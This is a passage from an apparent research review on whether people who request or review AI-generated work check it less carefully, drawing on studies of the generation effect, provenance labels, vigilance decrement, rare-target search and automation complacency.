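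If low effort reduces checking only by reducing ownership and then responsibility, the overall effect may be small. Suppose a fall of one standard deviation in effort lowers ownership by half a standard deviation, and ownership affects responsibility, and responsibility affects checking, just as strongly. Checking would then fall by 0.125 standard deviations (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Researchers would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, more than three times as many as Rose and colleagues had.

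## Do people find mistakes more easily in material they produced themselves?

People who work on something get to know the material, which could help them check it even if their effort doesn't change how they feel about it. But someone can remember a line of code without understanding it, or understand it and still miss an error in it.

### The generation effect

People remember material they produced better than material they only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. *The Generation Effect* (Slamecka and Graf, 1978) established it with 24 students and 100 cards. Half of the students saw a word, a rule such as "synonym", and the first letter of a second word, which they had to produce. From "rapid" and "f", for example, they produced "fast". The other half saw both words, and everyone read the pairs aloud. The clues left almost no choice, so both groups ended up with the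 same words, and the first group could not gain an advantage by picking words they found memorable.

The students then picked the second word of each pair from three options. Those who had produced the words recognized more of them and felt more confident about their answers. It made no difference whether they had four seconds per card or went at their own pace. In a second experiment, it didn't matter whether students knew a test was coming.

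In a third experiment, producing a word helped students recognize that word, but not the cue they had read to produce it. Someone who asks an AI for code writes the prompt and reads the code. If the same pattern holds, they should remember their prompt better than the code.

*Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023) compares two meta-analyses, published in 2007 and 2020, of experiments with simple materials such as words and numbers. On recognition tests, the memory advantage for material people had generated rather than read was 0.46 standard deviations in the 2007 analysis and 1.09 in the 2020 analysis. Schindler and Richter had to calculate the second figure from test statistics, which may explain part of the gap. The 2020 analysis covered 126 articles, and the overall advantage was about 10 percentage points. In both analyses, the advantage was largest when the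 test was delayed by more than a day.

In the 2020 analysis, the memory advantage for self-produced words was about 17 or 18 percentage points whether producing them was easy or difficult. If effort itself improved memory, the difficult tasks should have given a larger advantage. Meaningless strings of letters showed no advantage. Thinking about what the material means therefore seems to matter more than how hard the work is, so tedious effort like moving Joshi and Vogel's slider should not improve memory.

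In Schindler and Richter's meta-analysis of experiments with whole texts, people who had to produce part of a text learned more from it than people who read it, by 0.41 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average producer did better than about 66% of readers. But many of the individual experiments found no benefit. The participants only filled in missing letters or put scrambled sentences in order. Someone who writes a function from scratch makes far more decisions, so the benefit could be larger for them.

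### What people remember of AI-assisted work

Kazatchkova, Skorburg and Fiacconi (2026), in *How does offloading generative processes to ChatGPT impact learning and memory?*, tested the generation effect with an AI as the producer. Participants studied random five-letter acronyms, making up their own memory aids for some and typing out aids written by ChatGPT for others. They remembered less with ChatGPT's aids, even when a second experiment kept study time equal. The effort of typing out an aid did not make up for not having thought of it. The results have appeared only in a conference abstract, which doesn't give the size of the difference.

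In the better-known *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. Of the 18 people who used ChatGPT, 15 had difficulty quoting from their own essay afterwards. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026), Stanković, Hirche and colleagues object that the sample was too small for so many comparisons. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They also point out that the original paper contradicts itself about the quoting results of a later session, and that AI-written sentences may be more complex and so harder to quote.

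These objections weaken the paper's claims about brain activity more than its result about quoting. The ChatGPT group did significantly worse at quoting than both other groups, and Bergh and Vassar found a similar difference when they asked programming students to recall a line of their code. It is fairly safe to conclude that people remember less of what an AI wrote for them. But Stanković and colleagues are right that reciting a sentence is a poor test of whether someone understood the argument.

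People also forget which parts came from the AI. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), 184 people came up with solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans and then wrote a sentence about each solution, doing each step either alone or by copying from a chatbot. A week later they saw the sentences again and had to say where the idea and the wording had come from.

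| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% |

When people had put an AI's idea into their own words, they usually remembered the idea as their own, so they did worse than the 50% expected by chance at identifying its source. They also overestimated how well they had done, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

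This kind of mistake could lead people to check AI work less. Suppose an analyst takes a sales forecast from an AI and writes the paragraph around it. A week later, the analyst rechecks everything the AI contributed but skips the forecast, thinking it was their own. Zindulka and colleagues warn that people may trust a document too much for this reason. Their experiment found that people confuse AI work with their own, but it did not test whether this affects checking, because participants did not check anything.

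People who only read a text may not keep track of its source. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, showed 101 people trivia statements from six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written. Participants later recognized the statements well, but had no detectable memory of whether a statement came from one of the AI sites. They could barely remember the individual websites either, so they may have paid no attention to sources.

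### What people understand of AI-assisted work

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes an experiment by the company, which makes the Claude models. In it, 52 mostly junior software engineers built two features with a Python library that was new to them, then took a quiz on the concepts they had just used. Engineers who built the features with an AI assistant scored 50% on average, and those who worked without one scored 67%. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked them to identify and explain errors in code.

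The engineers without AI ran into more errors while working, and the researchers suspect that fixing these errors taught them to debug. If so, people who use an AI that gets everything right the first time miss some of the practice they need to catch its later mistakes. But the quiz tested knowledge of the library, so it doesn't measure how well the engineers would have checked their own features.

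How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four engineers had the AI write all their code, and they were in a group of heavy users who averaged below 40%. Two others also had the AI write the code but then asked it questions until they understood the result. They were among those who averaged 65% or more. These groups are tiny, and engineers who ask follow-up questions may have learned more under any conditions.

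In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a game similar to tic-tac-toe and asked them about their own code. Some students had a coding agent, an AI that edits the code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about what their code contained and what its parts were for. Their overall comprehension was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower.

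The agent's users were not clearly worse on one type of question, in which the researchers showed students a piece of their own code and asked how the page would behave if a certain part of it changed. Of all the questions, these come closest to bug-finding, since finding a bug means working out which part of the code makes the program behave wrongly. With the code in front of them, people may be able to work out much of what they didn't learn while the agent was writing it, if they have the time and are willing to do it.

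Among the students who used the agent, those who pasted in the task description as a prompt and automatically accepted edits understood less of their code. This comparison matters most for the claim about effort, because these students all had the same AI and differed in how involved they were. But they chose how to work, and those with a weaker grasp of web programming may have been more likely to paste and accept.

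However, an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues with 21 participants found no major difference in comprehension between people who worked with AI and people who worked without it (cited in Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*). A sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference. On balance, people who let an AI write their code probably understand it less well, at least soon afterwards, and the loss seems to depend on how they use the AI.

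### Proofreading one's own writing

Writers often say they can't see their own typos. Good readers use context to predict what comes next instead of inspecting every letter. They predict best when they already know the text, so they may read the word they expect instead of the word on the page. In the sentence "The best part of student like is socializing", the writer meant "student life" and may read "like" as "life".

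In one proofreading experiment, students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, they looked for errors in their own essay or in someone else's. They found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar ones. Yet familiarity also helped, because students who had first read a correct version of someone else's essay found more errors than students who had not. When the researchers waited two weeks before the proofreading, writers no longer did worse on their own essays. The researchers concluded that extreme familiarity with the text had probably caused the problem, and that having written it had no special effect.

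Other researchers later repeated the comparison with eye tracking. In their first experiment, students proofread their own writing just as well as they proofread other people's. In the second, students first studied their own text until they knew it very well, and the researchers found only a weak disadvantage that was not statistically significant. The evidence that people are bad at proofreading their own work is therefore weak. Students who spent longer proofreading found more errors, and they missed wrong words more often than misspellings. Programmers face a similar problem because software tools flag most misspelled commands but not a correctly spelled command in the wrong place.

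### Finding planted bugs in code

The study by Oertel and colleagues is probably the closest published test of whether producing code helps people find bugs in it. Its 35 participants included students, academics and professional developers. Each person wrote a solution to one small Java task alone, produced a solution to another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of a third. Once both solutions had passed a set of tests, the researchers planted four errors in each, for example by changing a plus to a minus. They planted five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants did not know in advance that they would have to look for errors.

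| | Own code | Code made with the AI | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| False objections | 3 of 127 | 4 of 116 | 17 of 134 |
| Share of finds that people credited to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

People found more errors in their own code, in less time and without raising more false objections. This suggests that they were better at telling errors from correct code, with no sign that they needed more doubt before objecting. But they knew that somebody else might have tampered with the code, so they had no reason to defend it. The evidence that people check their own code better than AI-made code is also modest. Oertel and colleagues compared the average time per error found, and the difference between own and AI-made code only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043).

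Memory seems to account for most of that difference. If 59.3% of the errors people found in their own code came from memory, they found about 52% of all the planted errors there by remembering the original, compared with about 27% in AI-made code. Of the errors they didn't find this way, they found roughly 76% in their own code and 72% in the AI's. These are rough estimates, since people can be wrong about how they noticed an error, but they suggest that when memory didn't help, people were almost as good at finding errors in the AI's code as in their own.

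Participants also did better with code they had requested than with code they had never seen. Most of the unseen solutions also came from an AI, so this resembles comparing a requester with a reviewer. A requester who has put in little effort may still check the code better than a reviewer, because the reviewer first has to work out what it is supposed to do.

People who put less work into using the chatbot, keeping more of its code unchanged and copying more of their prompt from the task description, also took longer to find each error. As in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, people chose their own way of working, so the lower effort may not have caused the slower error-finding.

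In screen recordings from before the error hunt, about as many people tested the AI's code as tested their own. Of the 35 participants, 26 ran the program when they had written it themselves and 25 when they had used the AI. The supplied tests were run by 25 participants on their own code and 27 on the AI's. But ten people said in interviews that they had checked the AI's code only superficially. They may have run the same tests but read the code less closely, which a screen recording would not show.

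### Slips and mistaken plans

The errors were planted after the programmers had written a correct version, so those checking their own code could notice when a line differed from what they remembered. They don't normally have this advantage, because when programmers make a mistake themselves, the version they remember already contains it.

How much an author's knowledge helps depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a programmer means to round only the total but puts the rounding step inside the loop that adds up the payments. This is a slip, because the plan was right but the code doesn't match it. Someone who knows the plan can find the slip by comparing the code with it, provided they read the line as written, not as intended.

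If the programmer wrongly believes that each payment should be rounded, remembering every line will only confirm that the function does what they intended. Similarly, in experiments by Trouche and colleagues, people kept their own wrong answers, but many rejected those answers once they thought the argument was someone else's. A colleague with different assumptions about currencies may find the rounding mistake more easily, even without having written any of the code.

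A requester who typed two sentences may never have thought about rounding. They would have no wrong belief to defend, but also no plan to compare with the code, so either way of rounding could look reasonable to them. If they had spent an hour deciding how the function should treat each currency, they could check the AI's code against those decisions without having written it. For mistakes like this one, effort spent working out the requirements may help more than effort spent writing the code.

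Oertel and colleagues could not test whether people are good at catching their own mistakes, because all their planted errors were departures from a working solution. Researchers would have to leave an author's own mistakes in place and give the same faulty code to its author and to someone who had only written the specification.

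## Does being told that an AI made the work change how closely people check it?

A programmer who gets a function from an AI has put less work into it than one who wrote it, and also knows that an AI wrote it. That knowledge could change how closely they check the code, regardless of how well they remember it or how responsible they feel for it. Researchers can isolate the effect of knowing by giving people identical work and changing only the provenance label, a notice of whether a person or an AI produced it.

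Participants in these experiments made neither version, so any difference in how closely they check comes from their beliefs about AI. The results are therefore most useful for predicting how closely reviewers check. Requesters also know that an AI made the work, but they chose to use AI, so they may have a higher opinion of it than the average participant does.

Checking work differently because it is labeled as AI-made can be reasonable rather than biased. Someone who has seen AI systems invent references has good reason to look up every reference in a report labeled as AI-written. The label does harm when it leads people to miss faults they would otherwise have caught, or to reject sound work.

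### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers attributed the mark at random to a colleague or to an AI grading system. It was always wrong by 3 points. Some teachers saw an exercise with four of its five answers right, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved a 2. The teachers then gave the mark they thought fair, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one.

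| | Average error, colleague's mark | Average error, AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too low (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Mark too high (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too low, teachers corrected it less if they thought an AI had given it. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' age, subject, county and other characteristics.

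When the mark was too high, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from the AI label bringing marks 0.63 points closer to the correct one to moving them 0.41 points further away. But an analysis of all the teachers together did find that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too high or too low. Under both labels, teachers corrected less of the error when the mark was too high, perhaps because they disliked giving a student a 2.

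These mistakes were easy to find because a checklist beside the exercise marked each answer as right or wrong, and a teacher only had to count. The AI label probably made teachers less willing to object to the error rather than less likely to see it. The data can't confirm this, because the mark under review was never correct.

The researchers think teachers took strictness as a sign of ability, as Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Teachers also rated the grader's ability, and in a mediation analysis, those ratings accounted for 73% of the label's effect on low marks.

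Other figures in the paper don't fit this explanation well. Teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI even when the mark was too low, though by less than when the mark was too high. If teachers defer to ability, they should have corrected the AI's low marks more than the human graders'. They also rated the graders after choosing their own mark, so some who had kept the 5 may have given a high rating to justify their decision. Teachers may instead have blamed a colleague's low mark on a bad mood or a grudge, and assumed that a machine had neither.

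The teachers rated the AI as less fair and less accountable than a colleague, and most did not want to use one for grading, but they still accepted its harsh grading mistakes. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that this gap between what teachers said about AI and how they behaved was the most surprising result.

### Comments labeled as human-written

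In the experiment in *Label Over Logic?*, people were stricter with AI-labeled comments than with human-labeled ones. Each of the 505 participants rated the logic of 32 comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that Nepalese people should go on fearing snakes because the fear has saved many lives in the past. Each participant saw all the comments with the same label (AI, human or mixed) or with no label.

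| Stated source | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

People who saw no label were about as strict as those who saw the AI label, so the difference between the human and AI labels seems to come from leniency toward work labeled as human rather than suspicion of AI. Adding "with AI assistance" to the human label did not remove this leniency. Participants took the phrase to mean that a person had the ideas and an AI polished them.

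Sound comments received similar ratings under every label, 3.84 on average, though greater generosity alone should have raised them under the human label. The rating gap between sound and fallacious comments was about 1.3 points under the AI label and about 0.5 under the human label. People who thought a person was mainly responsible for the comments were worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, which suggests they were less sensitive to argument quality as well as more lenient. They also finished in about 25 minutes on average, compared with 28 for everyone else.

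All the participants had just read an introduction to logical fallacies, so those who saw no label may have been more alert than ordinary readers. Even so, the result matters when people submit AI work under their own name, because a reviewer who assumes a colleague wrote a report may check it less closely than one who knows an AI did.

### Labels on code

The first experiments on how authorship labels affect code review came before modern chatbots. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which Huang and colleagues had 37 students review code changes from an automated repair tool. The researchers labeled some changes as the work of a man or a woman and others as the work of a machine. Students rejected more of the machine-labeled changes. This could mean that they checked those changes more closely, or that they rejected some without reading them. In another early experiment,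 by Bertram and colleagues, reviewers looked less at the code and more at its tests when they believed a machine had written the code.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java projects with a total of 12 bugs in code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. They told half of the participants beforehand that Copilot had written the code. They told the other half nothing about the source, and 11 of those 14 did not realize that an AI had written it. The informed participants fixed 57.7% of the bugs (about seven), while the others fixed 44.6% (about five). The informed participants also searched more and reported a higher workload.

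This is the best evidence that an AI label can make people check code more effectively, but the experiment was small and the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042). Participants could also use Copilot to repair the code, and those who knew an AI had written it used Copilot more, so some of their advantage may have come from Copilot's help.

In a larger experiment, reported in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 385 people to review code and accept or reject a proposed revision. The revision was either correct or incorrect, and was labeled as the work of a person or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect, whether the code was simple or complex.

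That doesn't rule out a moderate effect. If half of the participants saw each label and half of each group judged an incorrect revision, about 96 people per label judged incorrect revisions. With that many, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points in how often people accepted them. It could easily have missed a difference as large as the 13 points that Tang and colleagues found in bug fixing.

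In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, practitioners looked longer at code labeled as AI-generated, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of the same length. Short jumps usually go with line-by-line reading and long ones with skimming. Many participants said they had reviewed the labeled code more thoroughly, but the researchers conclude that these participants had only spent more time on it. That conclusion may be too strong, because someone who reads a function twice takes longer without making shorter jumps, and might find a bug the second time.

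The experiment also can't show how much of the extra time came from the belief that an AI had written the code. Besides attributing the code to an AI, the label highlighted it and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. In interviews, 14 participants said they had used the prompt, some to check whether the code matched it and others to understand what the code was for.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, tested a plainer label on 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code by fictional colleagues, three of them with planted bugs. One sentence in the description stated whether AI had assisted with the code. The engineers rated the code and its author about the same either way, and left about as many comments.

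Some participants may have overlooked the sentence labeling the code. The researchers did not ask whether they had noticed it, but 28 of 238 written remarks about AI-labeled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 about the other code. The number of comments is also an imperfect measure of scrutiny, because a reviewer can leave three comments about variable names and miss a bug.

### Why the results differ

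Some of the disagreement probably comes from how competent people think AI is. Butler and colleagues describe an experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, in which reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. Almost all of this difference came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code, which may be why the label did not lower their ratings.

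The Greek teachers may fit the same pattern. The AI label had its clearest effect on those who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. Familiarity may make people less suspicious of AI work. That would help those who were too suspicious, but it could lead others to miss more errors.

Expectations also change as AI improves. The students who reviewed machine-labeled code in 2020 had good reason to expect little of it. The version of Copilot that Tang and colleagues used mistakenly gave a lion feathers in a zoo management program. People today have different experiences with AI-written code, so the older results may not predict how they will respond to an AI label.

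The direction of the error matters too. AI work that looks fine but contains a mistake is like a mark that is too high, because in both cases the work seems better than it is. The AI label made no clear difference for those marks. Marks that are too low are more like false alarms from an AI code checker. If the result for teachers carries over, programmers would be slower to dismiss a false alarm from an AI than one from a colleague.

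The experiments also gave the AI different roles. Huang and colleagues' early experiment labeled the machine as the sole author, whereas the engineers at Microsoft read that a human author had used an AI assistant. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* treated work labeled "human with AI assistance" much like work labeled "human". People may pay little attention to an AI's involvement when a person is named as the author. But this can't explain why Singh and colleagues found no clear effect, because they attributed revisions to either a person or an AI.

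A label can also change what people look for. Of the 32 practitioners in the eye-tracking experiment, 12 said they had judged AI-labeled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect sound logic and looked for problems of style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. Suppose one reviewer of each kind checks the function that rounds each payment before adding. The label might make the distrustful reviewer more likely to find the bug and the trusting one less likely. If the two effects were equally large, an experiment would find no average difference, even though the label had affected both reviewers.

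How much a label matters depends on the task. Tang and colleagues told everyone to find and repair faults, so participants who knew the source could use it to direct their search. The teachers had the answer in front of them and only had to decide whether to overrule the grader. An AI label might therefore help people search for errors but also make them reluctant to object to the ones they find.

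### Thinking less of AI work without checking it more

Many experiments on AI labels measure how much people like the work. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments in which 27,491 people evaluated creative writing, mostly short pieces by ChatGPT. People gave lower ratings when they believed an AI had written the text or helped with it. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* puts the average drop at 6.2%. The researchers tried describing the AI in human terms and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. The penalty is small enough that smaller experiments could miss it, and an early version of the research, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), reported no meaningful effect.

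The penalty extends beyond fiction to argumentative essays. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that people rated the essays lower in quality when they learned that an AI had generated some of the content. Their ratings also often varied more, so the information seems to have affected some readers more than others.

Beliefs about effort may explain part of the penalty. In one experiment in the *Online Appendix* to Raj and colleagues' work, 2,753 people read a short story and estimated how much effort had gone into it. They thought less effort had gone into stories they believed an AI had written. Once the researchers adjusted for these estimates, the AI label no longer lowered ratings and even appeared to raise them, which fits the effort heuristic. But perceived authenticity and emotional impact also accounted for much of the penalty,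 and people who dislike a story may conclude that its author didn't try hard.

No one asked these readers to look for mistakes. Someone who finds a poem inauthentic may give it a low rating whether they reread it closely or skim the rest. In another experiment, researchers asked some people to judge stories for artistry and others to judge them for objective quality and coherence. The penalty did not differ significantly between the groups, but a coherence rating can't show whether anyone noticed a contradiction in the plot.

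An AI label does not always change how people respond to an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and labeling them as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* that most participants believed the labels. Participants may have ignored the source, or they may have checked the argument more closely and found nothing wrong. An experiment comparing sound messages with flawed ones could separate these explanations.

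Reviewers' stated views on AI code may not reliably predict their behavior. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers said they were less willing to accept AI-generated revisions than human ones, even when the code had passed automated tests. But when Singh and colleagues gave people actual revisions to accept or reject, the AI label made no clear difference to their decisions.

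Butler and colleagues measured both engineers' opinions of code and the number of comments they left in the same reviews. Besides the sentence about AI, each piece of code carried the name of a fictional author with a junior or senior job title. Engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior colleague had written it. But they left about the same number of comments, which suggests that their lower opinion of the code did not lead them to object to more of it.

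## Do rare errors, long monitoring and costly checks explain missed mistakes?

A programmer who can get a function from an AI in a minute may have forty to approve by the end of the afternoon. Most will be sound, and reading one properly takes much longer than requesting it. A programmer who writes two functions a day by hand checks them under very different conditions. If the first programmer misses more bugs, the cause may be the long session, the rarity of bugs or the time each check takes, rather than how little work they put into the code. In that case, anyone checking the same forty functions would miss about as many bugs, regardless of who produced them.

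Much of the evidence for this rival explanation comes from studies of radar operators, airport screeners and radiologists. They didn't make what they were checking, so invested effort can't explain what they missed.

### Watching for a long time

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long airborne radar operators could work before they began to miss things. In his test, described in Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, people watched a pointer move around a blank surface, one step per second, and reported each time it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or on about 1% of its moves. After the first half hour, people missed many more skips, and their performance stayed low for the rest of a two-hour session. People who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered fully.

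Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for the fall in detection during long monitoring. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, compares results from three laboratories. In one, people's detection rate fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just over 50% within two hours.

Mackworth also tested whether people would do better if they had more reason to pay attention. He told some of them that an aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should expect more signals then, but this made no difference. Others received a phone call after an hour urging them to try harder, and their detection improved sharply. The call also interrupted the task, which may have helped by itself.

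Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, review two opposing explanations for why performance falls during long monitoring. One is that monitoring is demanding and uses up a limited supply of attention, which fits experiments in which performance fell further when the task was harder or people had slept too little. The other is that monitoring is boring, so people's minds wander, which fits experiments in which people did better with a second task or a more varied task. In one experiment, performance fell under both low and high mental load but held steady in between, although researchers have not always replicated this result.

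A third explanation, which Hemmerich and colleagues call the opportunity-cost model, is that people keep weighing the benefit of continuing against that of doing something else, often without realizing it. A programmer who has just approved thirty sound functions in a row might still be able to concentrate but see less and less reason to.

Since 1963, psychologists have also disagreed about whether people lose sensitivity (d′) during a long session or raise their threshold for reporting a signal (c). According to *The vigilance decrement*, a 1977 review by Swets found that people consistently became more reluctant to report signals, while sensitivity often held steady and otherwise fell by about 20%. However, a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions by See and colleagues found some loss of sensitivity in most of them.

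The dispute has lasted partly because the usual tests can't settle it. False alarms should fall if people become more reluctant to report, and rise if they lose sensitivity. But Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that in most vigilance tests people raise hardly any false alarms to begin with. Because the number can't fall much further, greater reluctance to report looks the same as lower sensitivity.

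A faulty line of code stays on the screen, whereas a skipped step on Mackworth's clock is over in a second. *The vigilance decrement* reports that Broadbent, reviewing the evidence in 1971, expected no fall in detection when signals stay in view. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammography in which sensitivity did not decline over time, and another in which people did better when they controlled the pace. Programmers usually set their own reading pace, so fatigue may be a weaker explanation for missed bugs than the clock test suggests.

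The clock test more closely resembles the task of watching an AI agent's actions as they happen and stopping a harmful one in time. In automated driving studies that Hemmerich and colleagues cite, drivers got worse at noticing critical events the longer they monitored the car.

### Searching for something rare

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if the errors stay in view, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and two colleagues demonstrated it in a 2005 experiment, described in his *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016). Volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed a much larger share of the tools when 2% of the images contained one than when 50% did, and they also raised fewer false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues,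 2026) cites experiments in which making targets rarer raised miss rates from 10% to between 30% and 40%, or higher.

Experts show the same effect. Wolfe and colleagues had radiologists read 100 breast X-rays in a test session, half of them showing cancer. Over many months, they also slipped the same 100 cases into a hospital's normal work, where only three or four of every 1,000 women screened have cancer. In normal work, radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than twice the rate in the test session. Normal work differs from a test in other ways, but the volunteers had shown the same pattern under controlled conditions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists similar findings for airport screeners and for drivers watching for hazards.

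Caruso and colleagues conclude from earlier research that rarity mainly raises people's threshold for reporting a target and has little effect on their sensitivity. People also give up sooner on each image. A higher threshold can be reasonable, because when faults are rare, a vague doubt is more likely to be a false alarm. In signal detection theory, the best threshold is

c = ln[((1 − p) / p) × (f / L)] / d′

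Here p is the share of items with a fault, f is the loss from a false objection, and L is the loss from missing a fault. The following thresholds treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad (f = L) and would give Ana, the hypothetical checker with a d′ of 2.12, the most correct judgments.

| Share of functions with a fault | Best threshold (c) | Faulty functions flagged | Sound functions flagged |
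|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 86% | 14% |
| 10% | 1.04 | 51% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 1.84 | 22% | 0.2% |

When 2% of functions are faulty, Ana gets the most judgments right by letting almost four out of five bugs through. That is a bad policy if a missed bug creates 40 hours of work and a false objection creates one. Her best threshold would then be about 0.10, and she would flag 83% of the faulty functions and 12% of the sound ones. Wolfe makes the same point about cancer screening, where fewer false alarms can't easily make up for more missed cancers.

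Part of the effect may come from haste. Someone who has clicked "approve" thirty times in a row may click it again before they have finished thinking. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that researchers could readily reduce how often people miss rare targets. As the title suggests, people missed few when they could correct their answers. But Wolfe reports that most of the remedies his laboratory tried did not work.

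Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned after each answer whether it was right. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes start counting more things as members of the rare category. A reviewer who seldom finds a real bug might similarly start objecting to variable names. Programmers rarely learn straight away whether an approval was correct, so their threshold for reporting a bug might rise less than in experiments with feedback.

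However, people can miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without feedback. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had people search for a letter T among Ls more than 1,400 times without feedback. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and in 50% for others. After one in four searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed a larger share of the targets when they were rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. The researchers did not control when people's minds wandered, so something else, such as tiredness, could have caused both the wandering and the misses. If mind wandering is the main cause, though, rarity and boredom may be largely the same explanation for missed targets.

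A particular kind of error can also be rare even when errors overall are common. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to see. Still, a reviewer who often finds missing error messages in AI code might keep looking for them but overlook a function that rounds each payment before adding them up.

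Experiments on AI output usually include far more mistakes than this. Half of the passages in Su and colleagues' experiment had flaws, and Tang and colleagues put 12 bugs into three small projects. If serious mistakes are rarer in the AI work that people approve every day, these experiments probably overstate the share that people catch.

### Relying on a machine that is usually right

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. They found that complacency appears mainly when people are doing other tasks at the same time, and that it affects both experts and beginners.

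The cockpit experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 fits this description. The students had to track a target and watch gauges, and the aid announced 94 of the 100 events, so they rarely learned anything new by checking the gauges. The low-prevalence effect could therefore explain many of the events they missed when the aid failed to announce them. It is a weaker explanation for why they followed the aid's wrong instructions, because the gauge readings contradicted those instructions.

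If people check less because a machine is usually right, they should check less still when the machine is better. In an early study of this with AI, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters tried less hard when the AI helping them was better.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that some studies reported automation bias, or relying too heavily on AI, while others reported little or none, even when the AI played a similar role. They note that overloaded users sometimes accept whatever the AI recommends and sometimes stop using it. They also describe customization bias, in which people who can adjust an AI system trust it too much because they mistake its output for their own knowledge. A requester who has spent an hour adjusting instructions might be prone to this, so invested effort could be a cause of automation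 bias rather than an alternative to it.

### Checking figures from company reports

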